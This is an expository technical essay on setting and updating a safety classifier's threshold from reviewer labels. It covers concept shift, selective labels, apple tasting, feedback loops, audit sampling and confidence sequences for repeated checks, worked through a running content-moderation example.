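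Researchers call this kind of change *concept shift*. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, define it as a change in how an item's label depends on its features. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes it as the hardest kind of shift for methods that estimate how common a class is, and reports no known method of this type designed to handle it.

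**Stricter or laxer reviewers.** Suppose the policy stays the same but reviewers start to demand more evidence and reject one in five flags they should confirm. Measured precision falls to 67%, while true precision is still 84%. Because of this labelling error, the rule raises the threshold to 3.5, which lets another 191 harmful requests through each day. The best threshold is 3.0, and the operator should correct the labels. Laxer reviewers, who confirm mistaken flags, have the opposite effect, raising measured precision and causing the rule to lower the threshold. A later section describes how Meta changed the way its reviewers label posts.

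| Cause | Precision at 3.0 | Flags a day at 3.0 | Rule's threshold | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 84% | 825 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Less harmful traffic (case A) | 56% | 308 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Reworded requests (case B) | 70% | 442 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Benign traffic that looks harmful | 61% | 1,140 | 3.5 (limit) | 3.3 |
| New version, scores 0.5 higher | 58% | 1,456 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Narrower policy | 67% | 825 | 3.5 (limit) | 3.1 |
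| Stricter reviewers | 67% (measured) | 825 | 3.5 (limit) | 3.0 |

The rule ends up between 3.4 and 3.5 in all six cases, while the best threshold ranges from 3.0 to 3.5.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against updating on precision alone has three premises.

1. *Different causes can produce the same precision.* If harmful requests fell to 446 a day, instead of the 250 in case A, precision at 3.0 would be 70%, the same as in case B.
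2. *The right response depends on the cause.* With 446 harmful requests a day, the best threshold is 3.2 and the classifier is working as well as ever. In case B the best threshold is 3.0 and the classifier needs retraining.
3. *A precision rule has no information about the cause.* It uses only the measured precision and the target.

It follows that a fall in precision doesn't by itself justify raising the threshold.

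An experiment by Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, supports the second premise. Their system sorts users' requests by intent and answers only when its confidence is high enough. Precision is the share of its answers that are right, and the target was 90%. When they raised the share of requests outside the system's scope to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old labelled data to match the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. In another test, they turned some correct outcomes into errors without changing the requests. Reweighting can't correct for this because the requests look the same as before. With a 5% change, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered about half of requests. With a 10% change, no threshold met the target, and the system stopped answering.

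In case B, the extra loss from following the precision rule depends on how heavily a miss is weighted. If a miss counts as 1.25 mistaken flags, the daily loss is 1,049 at the rule's threshold and 998 at the best one, a difference of only 5%. If a miss counts as ten mistaken flags, the loss is 5,967 at the rule's threshold of 2.64 and 5,193 at the best threshold of 2.17. Leaving the threshold at 2.41 would have given a loss of 5,423, so with that weighting, keeping the old threshold is better than following the rule.

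The rule could also be a reasonable bet for an operator who knows that most falls in precision come from a decline in harmful traffic. But to know that, the operator must have worked out what caused earlier falls, which requires data other than precision.

### Can other signals identify the cause?

One objection is that operators see more than precision, including how many items the classifier flags and how all the scores are distributed. The table suggests that this information helps. Flag volume falls in cases A and B, rises with benign look-alikes or the new version, and stays the same when the policy or the reviewers change. Operators should be able to distinguish some of the remaining cases from their records, which will include the dates of new classifier versions and policies.

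Flag volume doesn't always separate the first two causes, though. If there are 446 harmful requests a day and they look as they always did, the classifier flags about 442 requests at a threshold of 3.0, and about 134 of those flags are mistaken. Both figures are the same in case B. However, about 246 requests a day score above 3.5 with the usual requests, compared with only 182 in case B, because the reworded requests score closer to the threshold. An operator who knew how harmful requests' scores are usually distributed could see the difference within a day or two.

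This works only if the operator can rule out other explanations. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) studies how to estimate new class frequencies from unlabelled data by treating the data as a mixture of the known classes and finding the proportions that fit. This requires the items in each class to look as they did before. An operator in case B who made that assumption and used only the flag volume would estimate 446 harmful requests a day when there are 1,000.

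Even with labels, explaining a change in performance requires assumptions. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) presents a method that attributes a change in a model's performance to particular changes in the data. The user first supplies a causal graph, which determines the possible explanations. In one simulation, only the way labels depended on inputs changed, but the graph allowed for two other explanations, a change in class frequencies or a change in what each class looks like. The method therefore has to divide the performance change between these two incorrect explanations.

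Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that old labelled data and new unlabelled data don't determine a model's accuracy on the new data, unless some assumption fixes how the new labels depend on the inputs. They illustrate this with two bell curves, and the running example works the same way. Suppose an operator sees the score distribution of case A. Harmful requests may have become rarer, while harmful and harmless requests each look as they did before. A request scoring 3.0 then has a 17% chance of being harmful, and the best threshold is 3.4. Alternatively, users may be sending fewer high-scoring requests, while each score carries the same chance of harm as before. A request scoring 3.0 then still has a 45% chance of being harmful, and the best threshold is still 3.0.

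Labeling the flags would distinguish the two explanations here, because precision would be 56% under the first and about 78% under the second. Precision and the score distribution are therefore more informative together than either is alone.

A change in a safety classifier's scores is weak evidence by itself that the classifier has become less accurate. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested an alarm that compares a classifier's recent scores with a fixed earlier sample. The test data switched from benign prompts to mostly harmful ones. As Leong notes, the alarm could therefore be responding to the higher share of harmful prompts as well as to new wording, and the test doesn't show whether the classifier's accuracy had fallen.

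In two situations, precision, flag volume and the scores together still don't reveal the cause. The first is when either a narrower policy or stricter reviewers could explain the fall. In the example, both produce the same scores, the same flags and the same labels on every flag. The best thresholds are close, at 3.1 and 3.0 respectively, but the remedies differ. If the policy has narrowed, the labels are right and the classifier needs retraining, whereas if reviewers have become stricter, retraining on their labels would teach the classifier their mistakes. A formal policy change will be on record, but reviewers' standards can change without anyone deciding to change them.

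The second situation arises when harmful requests become indistinguishable from benign ones. Suppose 554 of the 1,000 harmful requests are reworded so well that their scores follow the benign curve. The score distribution is then the same as if benign requests had replaced those 554. The number of confirmed flags differs by less than one a day, and the best threshold is about 3.2 in both cases. But 691 harmful requests a day get past a threshold of 3.0 if the 554 are hidden, compared with 138 if they have been replaced, so only the hidden case calls for a better classifier.

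More unlabelled traffic wouldn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that return several possible labels, with a threshold for each class. It proves that two situations can have the same old labelled data and the same new unlabelled inputs but require different thresholds. A method that sees no new labels must act the same way in both, so to be reliable in both it has to return more labels than necessary in one of them. The result allows for any kind of shift, so it doesn't apply if the operator can safely assume, for example, that only prevalence has changed.

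Han and colleagues show that, without such an assumption, a large enough labelled sample of new items from every class can determine the thresholds. The labels that a precision rule collects cannot replace that sample, because they all come from items that score above the threshold, and nearly all of the 554 hidden requests score below it.

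## How the threshold shapes the labels it is judged by

When reviewers see only flagged items, the threshold determines which items get labeled. In the running example, at a threshold of 3.0, reviewers can find the 134 mistaken flags a day but never see the 309 harmful requests that pass. If the rule raises the threshold to 3.5, reviewers stop seeing another 302 requests a day, 191 of them harmful, and lose the labels that could show the rise was a mistake.

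*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. In bail decisions, one of the paper's examples, a court finds out whether a defendant would have failed to return only if the judge released them, so the known outcomes are not a random sample of defendants. The paper's method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges. A lenient judge releases more people, which leaves more known outcomes for testing a stricter policy.

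A more lenient threshold is much harder to test than a stricter one. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on a model for small loans. If the model rejected someone whom a loan officer had accepted, he could look up whether the borrower repaid. If the model accepted someone whom the officer had rejected, there was no repayment record because no loan had been made.

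Thresholds have the same asymmetry. An operator considering a change from 3.0 to 3.5 already has labels for the requests that would no longer be flagged, but one considering 2.5 has no labels for the 631 extra requests that would be flagged each day. Without further assumptions, any number of those requests could be harmful, so precision at 2.5 could be anywhere from 47% to 91%. The true value is 58%. The bounds that D'Amour describes come from the same reasoning, which assumes first the worst and then the best about every case without an observed outcome.

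*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the standard statistical adjustments for a biased sample often fail when past decisions determine which items get labelled, even if the data include everything relevant to those decisions. These adjustments typically give extra weight to labelled items that resemble the unlabelled ones, but if a hard threshold has always been set at 3.0, no request that scored 2.7 has a label. Labels from a month when the threshold was lower would help, provided the traffic hasn't changed since.

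### Apple tasting

Learning theorists had studied a version of this problem much earlier. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, considered a learner that accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether it was right only when it accepts. The name comes from sorting apples, where tasting an apple reveals whether it is rotten, but apples thrown away untasted are never checked.

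Flagging an item for review corresponds to tasting, because the review produces a label. Other systems get labels mostly for the items they let through. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter, which users correct only when spam reaches the inbox because they rarely look in the spam folder. A chatbot that blocks requests automatically may get no labels for either blocked or allowed requests, because nobody reviews the blocked ones and people who receive harmful answers have little reason to report them.

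How much does one-sided feedback cost? Take an ordinary learner that hears the right answer every time and makes at most M₊ mistaken flags and M₋ misses. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to turn it into a learner that gets feedback only on its flags. As Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report, the expected number of mistakes over T items is then at most

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

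A square root like this comes from balancing mistaken flags against misses. If the learner also flags a random fraction r of the items it would otherwise pass, it adds at most rT mistaken flags. The ordinary learner would learn from each miss immediately, but this one repeats the miss about 1/r times before a random flag reveals it, which makes M₋/r misses in total. The sum rT + M₋/r is smallest when r = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋). If M₋ is 5 and T is 10,000, the learner should flag about 2.2% of those items at random, and the bound on its mistakes rises from M₊ + 5 to M₊ + 447.

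The number of extra mistakes that one-sided feedback causes also depends on what there is to learn. Raman and colleagues analyse a case that amounts to having one harmful phrase among endlessly many harmless ones. With full feedback, a learner can pass everything, miss the phrase once and never miss it again. With feedback only on flags, the number of mistakes grows with √T. If instead every phrase but one is harmful, the learner can flag everything, and its first mistaken flag reveals the exception. One-sided feedback therefore adds the most mistakes when harm is rare, as in the running example.

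Chase and Mehalel built a learner that doesn't need random flags. It counts how often each candidate rule would have flagged an item that the learner passed, and it flags a new item when the rules in favour of flagging have built up enough weight. This works well if one of the candidate rules is perfect, but if even the best one makes mistakes, random flags can help a great deal. When the best rule's mistakes over T items grow with √T, the learner's total mistakes grow roughly with √T if it flags some items at random and with T^(3/4) if it doesn't. For a million items, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 1,000 mistakes compared with about 32,000. Moderation is closer to the case without a perfect rule, since reviewers disagree on labels.

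### Four feedback loops

A precision rule changes the data that its next update will use. It does so in four ways, all of which can affect an operator at once.

The reworded requests of case B show how the label loop described above can end. The rule raised the threshold from 3.0 to 3.38 to bring precision back to its target. Before the change, reviewers could label 217 requests a day with scores between 3.0 and 3.38, of which 119 were harmful. Afterwards they labelled none of them. Precision was on target, so the rule stopped adjusting the threshold, and the remaining labels didn't show that 81% of harmful requests were now passing. Before the threshold was raised, the operator could have used labels already in the window to calculate that 55% of the flags in that range were harmful.

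This loop can affect some groups of users more than others. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis, 2024) describes a bank whose model overstates the risk of lending to one group. Few people in that group get loans, so the bank collects little evidence that could correct the model. Similarly, if a safety classifier gives low scores to harmful requests in a language it handles badly, reviewers will rarely see the requests that would reveal the problem.

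The volume loop leaves the labels correct but reduces their number. In case A, flags fell from 825 a day to 148 after harmful traffic declined and the rule raised the threshold. If reviewers label every flag, the typical sampling error in one day's precision grows from 1.3 percentage points to 3.0. With a step size of 1, chance alone then moves the threshold by about 0.03 a day. If the operator instead fixes the window at 500 labels, the noise stays the same but the window takes more than three days to fill, up from about 15 hours. A chance rise in the threshold reduces the number of labels further, so it takes longer to correct than a chance fall.

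In the behaviour loop, people may change how they present themselves to suit a policy, or decide whether to apply at all once they know what it is. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) lists this separately from one-sided labels among the reasons why real data don't behave like independent draws from a fixed source. Researchers use the term *performative prediction* for cases where a model's predictions change the data it is meant to predict. The best threshold for last month's traffic may therefore work poorly once users have responded to it.

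Suppose everyone whose harmful request is blocked tries again once, with wording that scores one point lower. Of 1,000 people, 309 get through the first time, as before, and another 383 get through on the second attempt, so the share who get an answer rises from 31% to 69%. Yet precision also rises, from 84% to 88%, because the people who fail twice add 309 correct flags. The rule then lowers the threshold slightly. Once people learn to start with the new wording, which is case B, the rule raises the threshold to 3.38, where even the original wording gets through 45% of the time.

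Harmless users adapt too. If half of the people behind the 134 mistaken flags stop asking, precision rises to 91%, even though the classifier is no better and its mistakes have driven away people the system should have served.

The complaint loop arises when the operator uses appeals or thumbs-down reports as labels. These come mostly from people the system blocked. Suppose half of the people behind the 134 mistaken flags complain, and so do a tenth of those behind the 691 correct ones, giving 67 justified complaints and 69 unjustified ones. If the operator counts every complaint as a mistaken flag and every other flag as correct, measured precision is 84%, which happens to match the true figure. Now suppose 30% of the correctly blocked people complain, whether out of annoyance or in the hope of loosening the filter. Measured precision falls to 67%, although the traffic and the classifier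 have not changed, and the rule raises the threshold to its limit of 3.5. The change then looks like a success because complaints drop from 274 a day to about 160, but they drop only because the system blocks fewer people.

Having reviewers check each complaint corrects those labels but doesn't make the people who complain representative of those who don't. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) study the general problem, in which cases with and without known outcomes differ in ways that nobody recorded. Users of a social network also report harmful posts that the classifier missed, but these reports don't show which posts it flagged wrongly. *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) shows that a learner that sees only positive examples cannot estimate its precision, because a rule that flags everything fits all of them. Complaints and reports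 are good for finding individual errors but poor for measuring error rates, which requires a sample that the operator chooses. A later section describes how Anthropic uses reports from its users.

### Auditing what the classifier lets through

In moderation, unlike in apple tasting, a reviewer can usually label a request without the system blocking it. An operator can therefore have reviewers label an audit sample of unflagged items as well.

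The simplest design is to sample all unflagged requests with the same probability, but this wastes most of the reviewers' time. In the example, 309 unflagged requests are harmful, and a random sample of 1,000 contains about three of them. Each sampled request stands for 99, so finding three would suggest about 300 misses. But on nine days out of ten the sample contains from one to six harmful requests, which puts the estimate between about 100 and 600.

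It is better to sample more heavily where misses are likely. This makes the sample unrepresentative, and the operator corrects for that by *inverse-probability weighting*, in which each labelled item counts as one divided by its probability of being sampled:

estimated harmful items = sum of 1 / (probability of being sampled), over all the harmful items found

An item with a one-in-five chance of being sampled counts as five when it is sampled, so on average it counts as one. Vishwakarma and colleagues' method, described earlier, weights its random checks the same way. This weighting works only if the operator records each item's probability at the time of sampling and every item has some chance of selection. A sample of only flagged items doesn't meet the second condition, because items below the threshold have no chance of selection.

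Suppose reviewers label 500 requests a day from each of three score ranges:

| Score | Requests a day | Harmful | Harmful among 500 labelled | Each counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and above (flagged) | 825 | 691 | 419 | 1.65 |
| 2 to 3 | 2,361 | 242 | 51 | 4.7 |
| Below 2 | 96,814 | 67 | 0.3 | 194 |

The audit helps most in the middle row. Reviewers can expect to find 51 harmful requests there, which gives an estimate of about 240 misses in that range, give or take 60. Uniform sampling of twice as many requests gave a much less precise estimate.

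The bottom row is much harder to estimate. On about seven days in ten, a sample of 500 contains no harmful requests, and the operator can then be 95% confident only that the whole range contains fewer than about 580 that day. Over 30 days, the 15,000 labels contain about ten harmful requests, which gives an estimate of 67 a day, give or take 40. Waiting 30 days is slow, but if the operator left the range out, measured recall would be 74% when true recall is 69%.

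Sampling the lowest scores can also detect a failure that no other signal reveals. In the earlier example, 554 harmful requests had either been perfectly disguised or stopped arriving. A week of sampling requests that scored below 2 would find about 20 harmful ones if they were disguised, and about one if they had stopped arriving.

Audit labels are useful for more than the current threshold. Cohen and colleagues note that checking a random item from the flagged set gives information only about that set, whereas a random harmful item can be used to test any set the operator might have flagged. If the audit finds a harmful request that scored 2.7, the operator knows that a threshold of 2.5 would have caught it and one of 2.9 would not. About 134 of the 500 labels in the middle row fall between 2.5 and 3.0, and from them the operator can estimate that about 150 requests in that range are harmful,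 give or take 40. Precision at 2.5 must then be roughly 55% to 61%. Without the audit, the operator knew only that it was between 47% and 91%.

### What the labels cost

The audit adds 1,000 labels a day to the 500 that reviewers already produce. Labelling errors matter much more in the audit than among flags. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of benign requests as harmful, they will mislabel five of the 500 requests that scored below 2. Each of these errors counts as 194 misses, so the operator would estimate nearly 1,000 misses that never happened. Even an error rate of 0.1% would add about 97, which is more than the 67 real ones. A second reviewer should therefore check every harmful label from the lowest range, which takes little time because there are so few of them.

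Reviewers who label flags spend most of their day reading harmful material. The audit adds comparatively little, about 51 harmful requests among 1,000, compared with 419 among the 500 flags. Boredom is the more likely problem, because someone who reads mostly harmless requests may stop reading carefully. Mixing audit items with flagged ones would help.

Privacy is harder to deal with. Flagged requests have at least raised some suspicion, while nearly everyone in the lowest score range has done nothing to attract attention. An operator can remove names and account details before review, delete the text soon afterwards and keep this part of the sample as small as the estimate allows. Strangers are still reading private messages, however, and for some services the law or their own promises to users may rule that out.

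Some labels can be obtained only by letting a suspect request through. A chemistry question may look dangerous until its innocent purpose becomes clear three messages later. If the system blocks the first message, nobody learns the purpose. The operator could let a random 2% of flagged requests continue, but in the example this would mean answering about 14 harmful requests a day that the system would otherwise have stopped. Few operators would or should accept that for requests about weapons. Where the possible harm is milder, they could sample only requests just above the threshold, more than half of which are benign.

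*Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between short-term accuracy and long-term information. A talk by IBM Research (2021) combines the two in a single sum for decisions such as loans. Accepting a case adds 1 − c if it turns out well and −c if it doesn't, rejecting it adds nothing, and later decisions count for less than earlier ones. A policy that maximises this sum will accept some cases at an expected loss if the information improves later decisions enough. By the same reasoning, an operator who plans to replace a classifier next month has less to gain from accepting such cases than one who will keep it for a year.

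### Exploring within an error limit

Researchers use the term exploration for making some decisions mainly to learn from them. Many earlier exploration methods don't limit the errors this causes. Keswani and colleagues cite one that starts by accepting every case, which a bank could hardly afford to do with loans. Their own method caps the share of positive decisions, such as approved loans, that are wrong. For a safety classifier that learns from its flags, the positive decisions would be flags, and the cap would set a minimum precision.

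The method divides possible cases into two regions. Cases that resemble ones with plenty of known outcomes belong to the "exploit" region, where the method follows its trained classifier. All other cases belong to the "explore" region, where the method makes some positive decisions to see the outcomes. As outcomes accumulate, cases move from the explore region to the exploit region and never return. The classifier has to meet a stricter error limit than the system as a whole, which leaves room for mistakes made while exploring.

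In the running example, 134 of 825 flags are mistaken, or 16%. If the operator accepts up to 20%, it can flag 38 more requests a day from below the threshold even if all of them prove benign, since 172 mistakes in 863 flags is just under 20%. Where a flag blocks the user, this cap limits how many harmless people the experiment affects. Where reviewers can read unflagged requests directly, an audit gets the same labels without blocking anyone, so this kind of exploration makes sense mainly for systems that can get a label only by flagging the request.

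Keswani and colleagues prove that their method stays within the error limit, that its performance for each group doesn't decline from one round to the next, and that its decisions approach those of the best classifier that meets the limit. On datasets about income and credit, it found more of the true positives in every group, though its overall performance was slightly lower. The proofs assume that every batch of cases comes from the same unchanging population. That is a reasonable approximation for some lenders, but in the behaviour loop the population changes in response to the decisions. Because cases never return to the "explore" region, an operator whose users reword their requests would have to add a way to discard old labels and explore again.

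## What small windows and repeated checks do to the estimate

Even a random sample of flags gives only an estimate of precision, and an estimate from a small sample can be far from the true value. In the running example, 84% of the flags at a threshold of 3.0 are correct. Reviewers who label 50 of them will find 42 correct on average, but could easily find 38 or 46 in a single batch.

### How far chance moves precision

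The typical size of this error is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true precision and n is the number of labels. With a true precision of 0.84 and 50 labels, it is √(0.84 × 0.16/50), or 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of windows give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true precision, or 10.2 points here. Halving the error takes four times as many labels, and getting 95% of estimates within 2 points takes about 1,300.

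Consider a rule that raises the threshold whenever fewer than 40 of the last 50 flags are correct. Suppose the traffic hasn't changed and true precision is still 84%. The chance that the rule acts anyway is

P(fewer than 40 correct) = Σ C(50, k) × 0.84^k × 0.16^(50 − k), for k from 0 to 39

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to pick k flags out of 50. The sum is 16.6%, so the rule acts wrongly in about one window in six. Over ten separate windows, the chance of at least one wrong move is 1 − (1 − 0.166)^10, or 84%, which is about five in six.

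The same rule catches large falls well. If precision drops to 70%, as it did in case B, the rule moves the threshold 92% of the time. But large falls may be rare, in which case most of the rule's moves are mistakes, for the same reason that most flags are mistaken when harm is rare. If one window in twenty follows a fall to 70% and the rest follow no change, only 23% of the moves respond to a real fall.

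The precision rule described earlier is less sensitive to chance because it moves the threshold in proportion to the gap. With 50 fresh labels at each update and a step size of 1, the threshold varies around 3.0 with a typical error of about 0.07. At 3.07, the classifier misses 25 more harmful requests a day than at 3.0 and wrongly flags 28 fewer benign ones, so the noise does little harm in a stable month.

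In practice the operator doesn't know the true precision and has to work back from the sample. The obvious method is to put the observed share into the formula for the standard error, but this fails when nearly all the flags are correct. Ten correct flags out of ten would give 100%, plus or minus nothing. The Wilson interval avoids this by keeping every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error worked out for that p. If the observed share is s and z is 1.96, its two ends are

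(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 correct out of 10, this gives 72% to 100%. For 42 out of 50, it gives 71% to 92%.

| Labels in the window | 95% of windows fall within | Wilson interval if 84% are correct | Chance of measuring below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±10.2 points | 71% to 92% | 17% |
| 200 | ±5.1 points | 78% to 88% | 5% |
| 500 | ±3.2 points | 81% to 87% | under 1% |
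| 1,300 | ±2.0 points | 82% to 86% | under 0.01% |

A window that looks large enough overall can be too small once the operator splits it by language or harm category. If 500 labels are spread equally over ten languages, each language has 50. Even if true precision is 84% in every language, there is an 84% chance that at least one has fewer than 40 correct flags. Real traffic is less even, and a language with 2% of the flags gets only ten labels. If eight of those are correct, the Wilson interval for precision runs from 49% to 94%. Splitting by five harm categories as well gives 50 cells, and estimating precision to within 5 points in every cell takes about 10,300 labels, or three weeks at 500 a day. The operator can sample the small groups more heavily, but should still change their thresholds less often.

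### Choosing the length of the window

Collecting labels for longer reduces the sampling error, but it also brings in older traffic. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) bounds the total error by the sum of the sampling error and the error from using older data. If the quantity being estimated changes by at most Δ per period and each period supplies one observation, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3), and the remaining error is proportional to Δ^(1/3).

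Suppose reviewers label 50 flags a day and true precision is falling by half a percentage point a day. An estimate averaged over the last k days lags behind true precision by (k − 1)/4 points and has a typical sampling error of 5.2/√k points. The sum of the lag and the sampling error is smallest at about five days, when the lag is 1 point and the sampling error is 2.3. A 30-day window reduces the sampling error to 0.9 points but lags by more than 7. If precision fell eight times more slowly, the best window would be four times as long, about 19 days, and the total error would roughly halve.

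Operators rarely know how fast their traffic is changing, so the method of Han, Huang and Wang chooses the window from the data. It compares each window's average with the averages of all the shorter windows inside it. If two averages differ by more than their combined sampling margins, the method treats the excess as a sign of bias from out-of-date data. It then picks the window with the smallest sum of sampling margin and apparent bias. Up to a logarithmic factor, the result is about as accurate as if the best window were known in advance. *Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2025) reaches optimal error rates without an explicit window by using wavelets, a technique for separating signal from noise.

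The proofs in Han, Huang and Wang's paper require each batch to be independent of what came before. A precision rule breaks this condition because earlier labels move the threshold, which determines which items enter the next batch. An operator could come closer to meeting the condition by applying the method to an audit sample.

### Overlapping windows and slow corrections

Many operators recompute precision every day over a multi-day window. If the window holds 500 labels and 50 arrive each day, today's window shares 450 labels with yesterday's. If true precision is 84%, measured precision falls below 80% in under 1% of windows. But if it fell below 80% yesterday, the chance that it does so again today is about one in two. Five low readings in a row may therefore come from one unlucky batch of labels counted five times.

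A longer rolling window also removes less noise from the threshold than expected, because each batch counts in several updates. If one day's batch of 50 flags contains five more mistakes than usual, its precision is 10 points too low. With a 50-label window and a step size of 1, the rule raises the threshold once, by 0.1. With a 500-label rolling window, the batch lowers measured precision by only 1 point, but it stays in the window for ten days, and the rule adds 0.01 each day. The total increase is again 0.1, apart from any corrections the rule makes in the meantime. If the operator instead updates the threshold only once for every 500 new labels, the batch counts once and raises the threshold by 0.01.

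Old labels also act like a delay. With a step size of 1 and daily updates, the swings near 3.0 die out if the window covers 13 days or fewer. If it covers 14 or more, they persist unless the operator corrects the old labels for the change in threshold.

Because of the volume loop described earlier, a chance rise in the threshold takes longer to correct than a chance fall. The gap between precision and its target, which drives the correction, is also smaller after a rise, because precision can exceed a target of 84% by at most 16 points. Suppose reviewers label 5% of flags and the rule updates after every 50 fresh labels. Ignoring sampling error, the threshold takes two updates and less than two days to get from 2.5 to within 0.13 of 3.0. It takes five updates and about eight days to get that close from 3.5.

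### Why a 95% interval fails when someone checks it daily

The Wilson interval is designed to be computed once, at a sample size that doesn't depend on the results. If an operator instead keeps adding labels, recomputes the interval every day and changes the threshold as soon as 84% falls outside it, each recomputation is another chance to change the threshold because of sampling error.

Medical statisticians met the problem of repeated checks in clinical trials, where doctors want to stop early if a treatment is clearly working. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeat a test with a 5% false alarm rate on accumulating data. The chance is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is certain. The calculation assumes a normally distributed outcome,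 but right-or-wrong outcomes behave similarly. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) simulated 10,000 comparisons of two groups with the same 10% success rate. The false alarm rate of a standard test approached 100% as it was repeated.

An average drifts by chance as data accumulate. Measured in standard errors, its largest deviation from the true mean after n observations grows without limit, though extremely slowly, at the rate of √(log log n). The deviation will therefore eventually exceed any fixed threshold, including 1.96 standard errors.

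If the number of looks is known in advance, a stricter test at each look can control the overall false alarm rate. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts that in one of McPherson's scenarios, testing at 1.07% on each of ten looks kept that rate at 5%. This correction is harder to apply to a moderation system, which may run for years without the planned end that a trial has. Discarding old labels raises the false alarm rate further, because each new window is an independent chance of error. Ten separate windows tested at 5% have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, compared with 19% for ten looks at accumulating data.

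### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, designed for continuous checking. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true value with 95% probability at any one sample size chosen in advance. With a 95% confidence sequence, the probability that every interval contains the true value, from the first label onwards, is at least 95%. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) attributes the difference to the position of "for all t", which is inside the probability statement for a confidence sequence. An operator can therefore check the estimate after every label and stop or act at any time, for any reason, and the chance that any interval has missed the true value stays at or below 5%.

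Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give a simple formula for one. For right-or-wrong labels, it comes to

observed share ± 0.85 × √((log log(2n) + 0.72 × log(10.4/α)) / n)

where log is the natural logarithm and α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. The log log term keeps pace with the slow growth of chance deviations. After 500 labels the margin is 9.1 points, compared with 3.2 for a single look. Part of the difference arises because the formula allows for the noisiest possible labels, those with a true share of 50%. Howard and colleagues recommend tighter bounds in practice, and one of them stays within twice the width of an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size. If that factor holds for moderation labels, an operator who wants to be within 2 points at every look needs up to about 5,200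 labels instead of 1,300.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain narrower intervals by imagining a gambler. To test whether precision is 84%, the gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each label before seeing it, at odds that would be fair if precision were 84%. If it is, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore reject 84% if the gambler does reach 20 units. A separate game runs for every other possible value of precision, and the 95% interval contains the values whose games have not reached 20 units.

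Suppose the gambler suspects that precision has fallen to 70%. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.70/0.84, or 0.83, after each correct flag, and by 0.30/0.16, or 1.875, after each mistaken one. If the gambler is right, the money reaches 20 after about 50 labels on average. The earlier rule also used 50 labels, but its chance of a false alarm was 17% in each window, while the gambler's is at most 5% over the whole run. But a bet designed for 70% tends to lose money if precision has fallen only to 80%, so Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the bets using the labels already seen.

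Their method assumes that the expected value stays constant. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, point out that some of Howard and colleagues' bounds don't need this assumption. When the traffic changes, though, these bounds cover the average since the start of the run, which can differ greatly from today's value. After 90 days at 84% and ten days at 70%, with equal numbers of labels each day, the average is still 82.6%. A confidence sequence remains valid under repeated checks, but the operator still has to decide when to discard old data.

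### Moving a threshold only when a bound allows it

Vishwakarma and colleagues built this kind of bound into the threshold rule of their method for spotting unfamiliar inputs, described earlier. A high score means that an input looks familiar, and the rule limits "false positives", which are unfamiliar inputs it accepts. For a safety classifier, the equivalent is a harmful request that passes, so a 5% limit on false positives corresponds to a recall of at least 95% on harmful requests.

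The threshold starts at its maximum, so at first every input goes to a person. Later, people label only the inputs that score at or below the threshold and a random share p of the rest. Each unfamiliar input found in a random check counts as 1/p inputs. After each input, the rule estimates for every candidate threshold what share of unfamiliar inputs would score above it, and adds a margin, ψ. It then uses the lowest threshold that keeps the total within the limit. If no threshold does, people keep labelling everything.

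With scores reversed, so that a higher score means more likely harmful, the rule would start by flagging everything and raise the threshold as evidence accumulated. The margin is

ψ = √((3c/N) × [2 log log(3cN/2) + log(2L/δ)])

Here N is the number of unfamiliar inputs found so far, L is the number of candidate thresholds and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The log log term allows for looking at the estimate any number of times, and the term with L allows for choosing among many thresholds. The remaining quantity, c = 1 − β + β/p², accounts for the added uncertainty from the random checks, where β is the share of the N inputs that came from them.

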